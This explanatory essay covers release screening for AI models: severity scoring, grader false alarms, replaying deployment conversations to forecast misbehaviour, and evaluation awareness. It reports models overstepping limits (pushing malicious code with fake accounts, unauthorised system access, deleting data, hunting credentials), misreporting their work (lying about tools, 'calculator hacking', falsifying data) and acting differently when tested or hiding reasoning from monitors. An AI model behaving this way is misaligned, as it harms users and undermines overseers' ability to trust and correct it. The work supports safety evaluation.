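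AISI (2026) then recreated the scenario in simulation and ran it with several models, including newer Claude models. The newer ones attacked less often, but they also more often described the situation as a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the newer models attacked less because of better training or because they recognized the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

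Replaying a known incident is an efficient way to compare versions because the harm is common in that scenario. About 150 runs of each version would be enough to detect a halving of the 21% rate. However, the result would apply only to that scenario, and somebody first has to discover the incident.

The rate also counts actions of very different severity equally. In the worst of the nine runs, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. This happened in one run of 43, which is compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 12%. Detecting a halving of that rate would take about 1,600 runs of each version, ten times as many as for unsanctioned actions in general.

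### Putting numbers on severity

To compare the tails of two versions by severity, a developer has to decide how much worse one harm is than another. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, which a language model sorted into four levels of harm. The share of complaints at each level shows how much such a comparison depends on the numbers a developer assigns to the levels. The shares don't measure how common each level is in ordinary use, because the complaints are unverified and people are more likely to post about bad experiences.

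| Level of harm | Share of reports | Score on an even scale | Score on a steep scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible: no real damage | 40.7% | 0 | 0 |
| Minor: recoverable loss | 38.1% | 1 | 1 |
| Significant: real cost to recover | 17.1% | 2 | 10 |
| Severe: irreversible or critical | 3.4% | 3 | 100 |

Severe cases make up 12% of the total harm on the even scale and 62% on the steep scale. If nothing else changed, an update that doubled the number of severe cases would raise the average by those same percentages.

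If each run gets a single level, a quantile avoids this problem because it depends only on the order of the levels. The 99th percentile of these reports is "severe" on both scales. But if the developer adds up scores over the steps of a run, the order of the totals depends on the numbers assigned to the levels. Four minor harms are worse than one severe harm on the even scale, while on the steep scale it takes more than a hundred minor harms to exceed a severe one.

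Adding up the scores of each step can also make a long run look harmful when it isn't. On the scale that Pan and colleagues use, every read scores 0.4, so 50 reads use up the budget of 20, and 33 add as much as a deletion. If an update made an agent check its work more carefully, raising the number of reads from 30 to 60, it would add 12 to the total of every run. A comparison of totals would then show a regression at every quantile, although the agent had done nothing harmful. Harmless steps should therefore score exactly 0 in a release screen.

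A developer could instead score each run by its worst step. Long, harmless runs would no longer look dangerous, but an agent that leaked one customer's address would get the same score as one that leaked a thousand in separate steps. It seems sensible to record both the total and the worst step and decide in advance which can block a release.

The score should also reflect what the agent did to its environment, not just the words in its request. Under Pan and colleagues' rules, a tool called "delete" starts at a higher level than one called "tidy" that does the same thing. In a simulated task, the tester can check the files and accounts afterwards and score the actual damage, which is one of simulation's main advantages over live monitoring.

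### When most flagged runs are harmless

Even a well-designed score depends on the accuracy of the grader that assigns it. When harm is rare, most of the runs a grader flags can be harmless, even if the grader is nearly always right. If an agent causes severe harm in 0.01% of runs, for example, a grader that catches every case but also flags 1% of harmless runs would flag 100 harmful runs and 9,999 harmless ones out of a million, so about 99% of the flagged runs would be harmless.

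These false alarms can fill the whole tail. Suppose flagged runs score 100 and all others score 0. Then 1.01% of runs score 100, so the 99th percentile is 100. If an update makes severe harm ten times as common, at 0.1% of runs, the flagged share rises only to 1.10%, and both the 99th percentile and the CVaR at 99% stay at 100.

A reviewer therefore needs to check the flagged runs and reset the scores of false alarms to 0 before anyone compares quantiles or rates. An accurate review would cut the number of runs needed to detect the tenfold rise from about 163,000 per version to roughly 8,400, and the reviewer would read only about 90 flagged runs per version. The 99th percentile would then be 0 for both versions, so the developer would have to compare the rates of confirmed harm or the CVaR instead.

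Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search confirmed four incidents, or about one for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts. Anthropic already knew about all four.

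Reviewing flagged runs doesn't catch harms that the grader misses. An earlier Anthropic search of about 141,000 transcripts found only three of the four incidents because it left out transcripts from a set of runs that also had internet access. Checking a random sample of unflagged runs is a weak safeguard when harm is rare. Reading 3,000 of them and finding no harm rules out only missed-harm rates above about 0.1%, which is ten times the true rate in the example. It is more efficient to plant known harmful runs among the others and count how many the grader catches.

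Published checks of graders can be less informative than they look. Pan and colleagues randomly altered 10% of their scores, and the success rate of attacks rose only from 45.2% to 45.6%. But random errors matter much less when nearly half of the cases are harmful than when one in 10,000 is. The paper also lists false-positive rates for several filters, though each figure is actually the share of ordinary tasks that the agent failed, so even an agent with no filter has a rate of 43%.

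Grader errors distort a version comparison most when they differ between the versions. If the grader misses 20% of harms in both versions, both measured rates are 20% too low, but the ratio between them is still correct. If the new version explains its actions more persuasively and the grader's miss rate rises from 20% to 60%, the harm rate could double without changing the measured rate. The tester should therefore plant harmful runs in the style of each version and hide from the reviewer which version produced each run.

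## Forecasts from replayed conversations, checked against deployment

Rates measured in tests on prepared tasks may not hold with real users. OpenAI appears to have published the most extensive check of this. It replayed old ChatGPT conversations with new models and compared the results with those models' behavior in real use.

### Replaying a conversation with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method in five steps:

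1. They pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message (the prefix).
2. The candidate model writes the next response.
3. An automated audit searches the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. A grading model checks each response for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of flagged responses is the forecast.
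5. After release, the same grader checks real responses by the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. It excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files. The 20 kinds of misbehaviour included forbidden content, such as hate and sexual material, and dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished work.

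The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, but revised them on 20 April after making the simulation more realistic. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the outcomes couldn't have influenced the revised forecasts. However, the revised forecasts came too late to inform the release.

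### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000 responses, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The worst errors were about ten times larger. The table shows three of the better and three of the worse forecasts for GPT-5.4, in flagged responses per 100,000.

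| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row is impressive because the method predicted a threefold rise almost exactly. In the last three rows, the forecast was below GPT-5.2's rate but the actual rate was above it, so a developer relying on those forecasts would have expected improvements and got regressions.

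Williams and colleagues compared replay with two simpler methods. The first uses OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which are real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. These prompts cover only nine kinds of forbidden content. Across three releases, the rate of such content changed by at least a factor of 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the challenging prompts predicted seven (54%). Across all kinds of misbehaviour, replay predicted the direction of 84% of changes that large.

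With only 13 cases, the 95% interval for replay's 92% accuracy runs from about 64% to nearly 100%. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where neither the old nor the new model gave any unsafe answers to those prompts, so the forecast was no change. In the other ten cases, replay got the direction right nine times and the challenging prompts seven times. When the rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, replay was right in only eight of 14 cases, compared with nine for the challenging prompts.

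The second simple method, which assumes that nothing will change, was harder to beat. Replay's forecasts were closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, but they did no better on the average score that the researchers had chosen in advance (p = 0.66). Replay was closer in eight of the 11 cases where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but that comparison favours it, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least that factor in those cases. A developer also can't know before release which cases those will be.

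Unlike both alternatives, replay can find problems nobody thought to test for. GPT-5.1 introduced "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. Williams and colleagues found that their audit of replayed conversations would have revealed this before release. It was the only new kind of misalignment they knew of in those ChatGPT conversations. An audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misalignment. That would rule out new kinds more common than about one in 35,000 conversations, but only if the audit never misses a kind that appears at least ten times, and the single success with calculator hacking is weak evidence for that.

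### Where the errors came from

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would match the rates in real use apart from chance, so any further gap comes from the test environment. They then compared these results with GPT-5.4's responses to GPT-5.2's conversations. Both replays use the same model and environment, so the difference between their results comes from the conversation prefixes.

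Prefixes can differ because users may ask for different things a few months later, and because the earlier replies in each conversation come from the old model instead of the new one. This comparison doesn't separate the two causes.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. Without environment errors, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of the factor of 21 for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated responses differently from the live service, and they have since fixed that software. But when OpenAI repeated the check for the GPT-5.6 system card, a safety report that accompanies a release, the median environment error was still a factor of 1.5, and several errors were too large to be due to chance.

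A release screen can avoid some of this by replaying the same conversations with both versions. If the environment halves a behaviour's rate in both versions, the ratio between the rates is still right. OpenAI made the GPT-5.6 forecasts this way, comparing GPT-5.6 with a simulated GPT-5.5. The ratio would still be wrong if the environment suppressed a behaviour in only one version.

Using the same conversations also removes the effect of changes over time. In the GPT-5 series, the median variation in misbehaviour rates within one model's deployment was larger than the median change from one model to the next. Some of that variation came from changes to the models' standing instructions and other adjustments during deployment. A developer comparing this month's rate with last month's could easily mistake that variation for the effect of a model update.

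### Harms too rare to appear

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 responses has a 37% chance of containing no cases. Detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 3.7 million responses from each version, according to the earlier formula for harm rates.

Some of the published forecasts are already close to the limit. The forecast for extremism in GPT-5.4 was 1.3 per 100,000, which is two or three flagged responses in a simulation of 200,000, and the actual rate was 4.6 per 100,000.

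A tester would rarely encounter an event that occurs once in 200,000 messages, but it would happen 500 times a day on a service that handles 100 million messages daily. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including it.

They suggest sampling dangerous conversations more often and then correcting for the imbalance. This should be easier than reweighting logged runs, because each conversation needs only one weight, however many actions the agent takes. Another option is to extrapolate from milder cases, as Jones and colleagues do with their Gumbel-tail forecasts. Neither approach would help with a harm that depends on a new ability or tool if no old conversation gives the model a reason to use it.

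The study also doesn't compare tails as a quantile-based test would, because it counts flagged responses without scoring how bad they were. Quantiles of the flags wouldn't help, since the most common kind of misbehaviour, fabricated facts, affected 0.32% of GPT-5.4's responses, so the 99th percentile is 0 for every kind.

### One response is not a run

Each replay ends after one response, so it shows what the new model does in a situation that the old model helped to create, but not what situations the new model would create. Replay therefore leaves out what Li and colleagues, in their work on Didi, called the carry-over effect.

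Suppose a conversation has 20 responses, and each response by the old version has a 1% chance of being harmful, independently of the others. The new version has the same 1% chance unless the previous response was harmful, in which case its response is always harmful too. The old version's conversations rarely contain a harmful response just before the replayed one, so replay would put the new version's harm rate at about 1.9%. In real use, one harmful response would make all later ones harmful, and the rate would be 9.9%.

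The tail changes even more. If each harmful response scores 1, the 99th percentile of a conversation's total score rises from 2 to 19. Replay can't show this increase because it never produces a whole conversation with the new version.

Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their forecasts. This is somewhat reassuring about average rates in ordinary chats, where misbehaviour may seldom lead to more misbehaviour. It doesn't show whether harmful responses cluster in a few conversations.

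To measure the total, a tester has to let the new version continue the conversation and simulate the user's replies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes such tests, in which simulated users hold long conversations about mental health and self-harm. But it reports the share of all messages that were safe, which again leaves out how the unsafe ones cluster. The simulated users are also deliberately difficult, so the rates don't represent normal use.

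### Coding agents and simulated tools

Replay is harder for an agent because its next action depends on files and services that have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the harm the test is supposed to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model play the part of the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator could consult four things:

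- the original conversation, so that it could give the same answer to the same tool call;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands;
- a database of past tool calls and their results;
- read-only versions of network services.

Realism was measured by asking a judging model which of two continuations, one real and one simulated, was real. Without these four aids, the judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In two later uses of the method, for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, it picked the simulated one about 42% of the time.

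A coding agent's replayed turn can contain many tool calls, so this version captures some of the harm that builds up over a run. It misses harm that builds up over several exchanges with the user.

These agent forecasts have had one encouraging check against real use. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI predicted that it would take actions at severity level 3 more often than GPT-5.5 did. On OpenAI's scale of 0 to 4, level 3 means misaligned behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Monitoring of the model's use inside the company found increases similar in size to those predicted. But some of the replayed conversations came from staff already using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast did not rely only on the old model's data. OpenAI released the model anyway, noting that such actions were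 still rare.

OpenAI had also made forecasts for GPT-5.5, but later changes to the simulation made it impossible to check them fairly. A developer who wants to know how reliable its screen is should keep a copy of each version, or at least rerun the old forecasts with the latest version.

The test of GPT-6 Astra against GPT-5.6 Sol is the closest to the tail comparison needed to screen a release. Both models continued the same 54,218 Codex tasks, and a monitor graded the severity of each continuation.

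| Severity | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| 3 or above | 0.135% (73 tasks) | 0.063% (34 tasks) |

Astra had 53% fewer severe flags. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 30% to 69%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A test of this size can therefore detect when the rate of a harm that affects about one task in 700 is halved.

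A quantile would have been a poor way to find this difference, because the result depends on the exact percentile chosen. The 99th percentile is level 1 or 2 for both models, since far more than 1% of tasks have a mild flag and far fewer than 1% have a severe one. At the 99.9th percentile, Sol is at level 3 and Astra is at level 2 or below, but at the 99.95th, both are at level 3. Counting the tasks at level 3 or above shows the difference clearly without this dependence on the percentile.

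Astra had fewer flags overall, but it was flagged more often for searching for passwords and other credentials, an increase the total doesn't show.

Part of the reduction could come from the monitor, because it judges misbehaviour by reading the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before acting), and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. This would explain the whole difference only if the share of severe actions the monitor catches were less than half as large for Astra as for Sol. That gap seems large, but the developer could test for it by planting known cases in each model's style.

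OpenAI published these figures with the release, so they are a forecast that outside use has not yet confirmed. OpenAI says they mainly indicate risk inside the company, because the public uses the agent differently.

### Public conversations instead of private ones

Only the developer has its users' conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether outsiders could do something similar by replaying about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. WildChat's users shared their chats in return for free access to older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024.

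Forecasts from WildChat were less accurate than forecasts from recent private data, but still informative. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues report that the WildChat forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for the private data. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which would misbehave more often; guessing would be right half the time. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking at a similar rate in the replayed WildChat conversations and in real use, although the original conversations took place long before that model existed.

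Forecasts from WildChat were much less accurate for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to work in the background. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger for these than for the other kinds. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, so they could show little about how an agent behaves over a long task.

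They also replayed 10,000 conversations with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 look for any misaligned behaviour. For the 11 models also tested with Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents scenarios to provoke serious misconduct, the two rankings were almost the same (rank correlation 0.97). This might mean that ordinary chats reveal a model's tendency towards severe harm. Sheahan and Carroll also offer a more cautious explanation, that common, milder failures largely determine Petri's overall scores too. If so, an average score can rank models consistently without measuring severe harm, even when the test's scenarios are about severe harm.

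### When a model recognises the test

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model to classify each conversation as real or a test. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone would grade or monitor it.

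| Measure | Real use | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.4% | 98.9–100% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84–76% |
| Mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–27% (alignment tests only) |

For replayed conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use, and the copy classified 5.1% of the conversations as tests. This suggests that replaying a real conversation doesn't in itself make it look like a test, although GPT-5.2 was continuing its own past conversations here rather than an older model's.

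Simulated tools can undermine this. In the Codex comparison, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from several models. A commenter in an online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* notes that tool errors and other surprises, such as a file that has changed since the model last read it, can prompt such thoughts in real use too. An agent may also be most likely to do something drastic when it meets these surprises.

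Even 9.6% is about 150 times the share of tasks in which Astra received a severe flag. If the tasks that could lead to severe harm also tend to look like tests, awareness in a small minority of tasks could hide most of the severe cases.

Choosing a different summary of the scores doesn't help. Suppose two versions each do severe harm in 0.2% of runs in real use, and neither does any when it recognises a test. If the old version recognises 10% of the test runs and the new one 60%, severe harm will appear in 0.18% of the old version's test runs and 0.08% of the new version's. The mean falls by more than half, the CVaR at 99% falls by the same proportion, and the 99.9th percentile drops from a severe score to 0. All three wrongly show an improvement because they summarise the same misleading runs, and adding more runs would make the estimates more precise without correcting the error.

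To check whether test awareness explained the difference, OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither model had mentioned being tested. Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags, which makes that explanation less likely. But a model can recognise a test without writing that down, and excluding suspicious-looking tasks may remove the most dangerous ones.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, was more sceptical of its own results for Astra. The model falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated research task, but across Apollo's tests it mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it could do. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, given this awareness and the limited time Apollo had for testing.

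Test awareness can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In AISI's simulated cybersecurity challenges, Astra attacked outside software projects in some runs, and it often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, the test overstates the danger. AISI doesn't yet know whether this is the case, and it notes that other companies' models have acted out of bounds after wrongly describing parts of a real environment as simulated.

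### What the GPT-4o tests were missing

OpenAI tested the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 with real users, and they liked it. The company did not mention evaluation awareness in its account of the update.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong, and that night the company changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

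The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, the model's memory of each user, and recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that together they may have weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Because changes that pass separate tests can still cause a failure when combined, a release screen has to test the finished version.

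The A/B test tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the model. The expert testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users.

Comparing the tails of these metrics would probably not have changed the decision. A thumbs-up is a yes-or-no rating, so its quantiles contain no more information than the share of positive ratings. OpenAI could have averaged each user's ratings and looked at the least satisfied 1% of users. But people whose doubts or anger the model validated may well have been pleased with it, so the users most at risk could have been among the most satisfied.

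An ordinary comparison of averages would probably have been enough if there had been a score for sycophancy. Replaying old conversations and grading the responses for sycophancy could have provided that score without exposing any users to the new model.

Replay would not have caught every part of the problem. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. A single replayed response can show flattery, but not a user coming to depend on ChatGPT over weeks. Of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the later replay study, encouraging emotional reliance is among the closest to this harm. The GPT-5.4 forecast put its rate at a third of the actual one.

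OpenAI has since said that problems such as deception and unreliability can block a release based on testers' judgement, even if the A/B results look good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let users volunteer to try some updates early.
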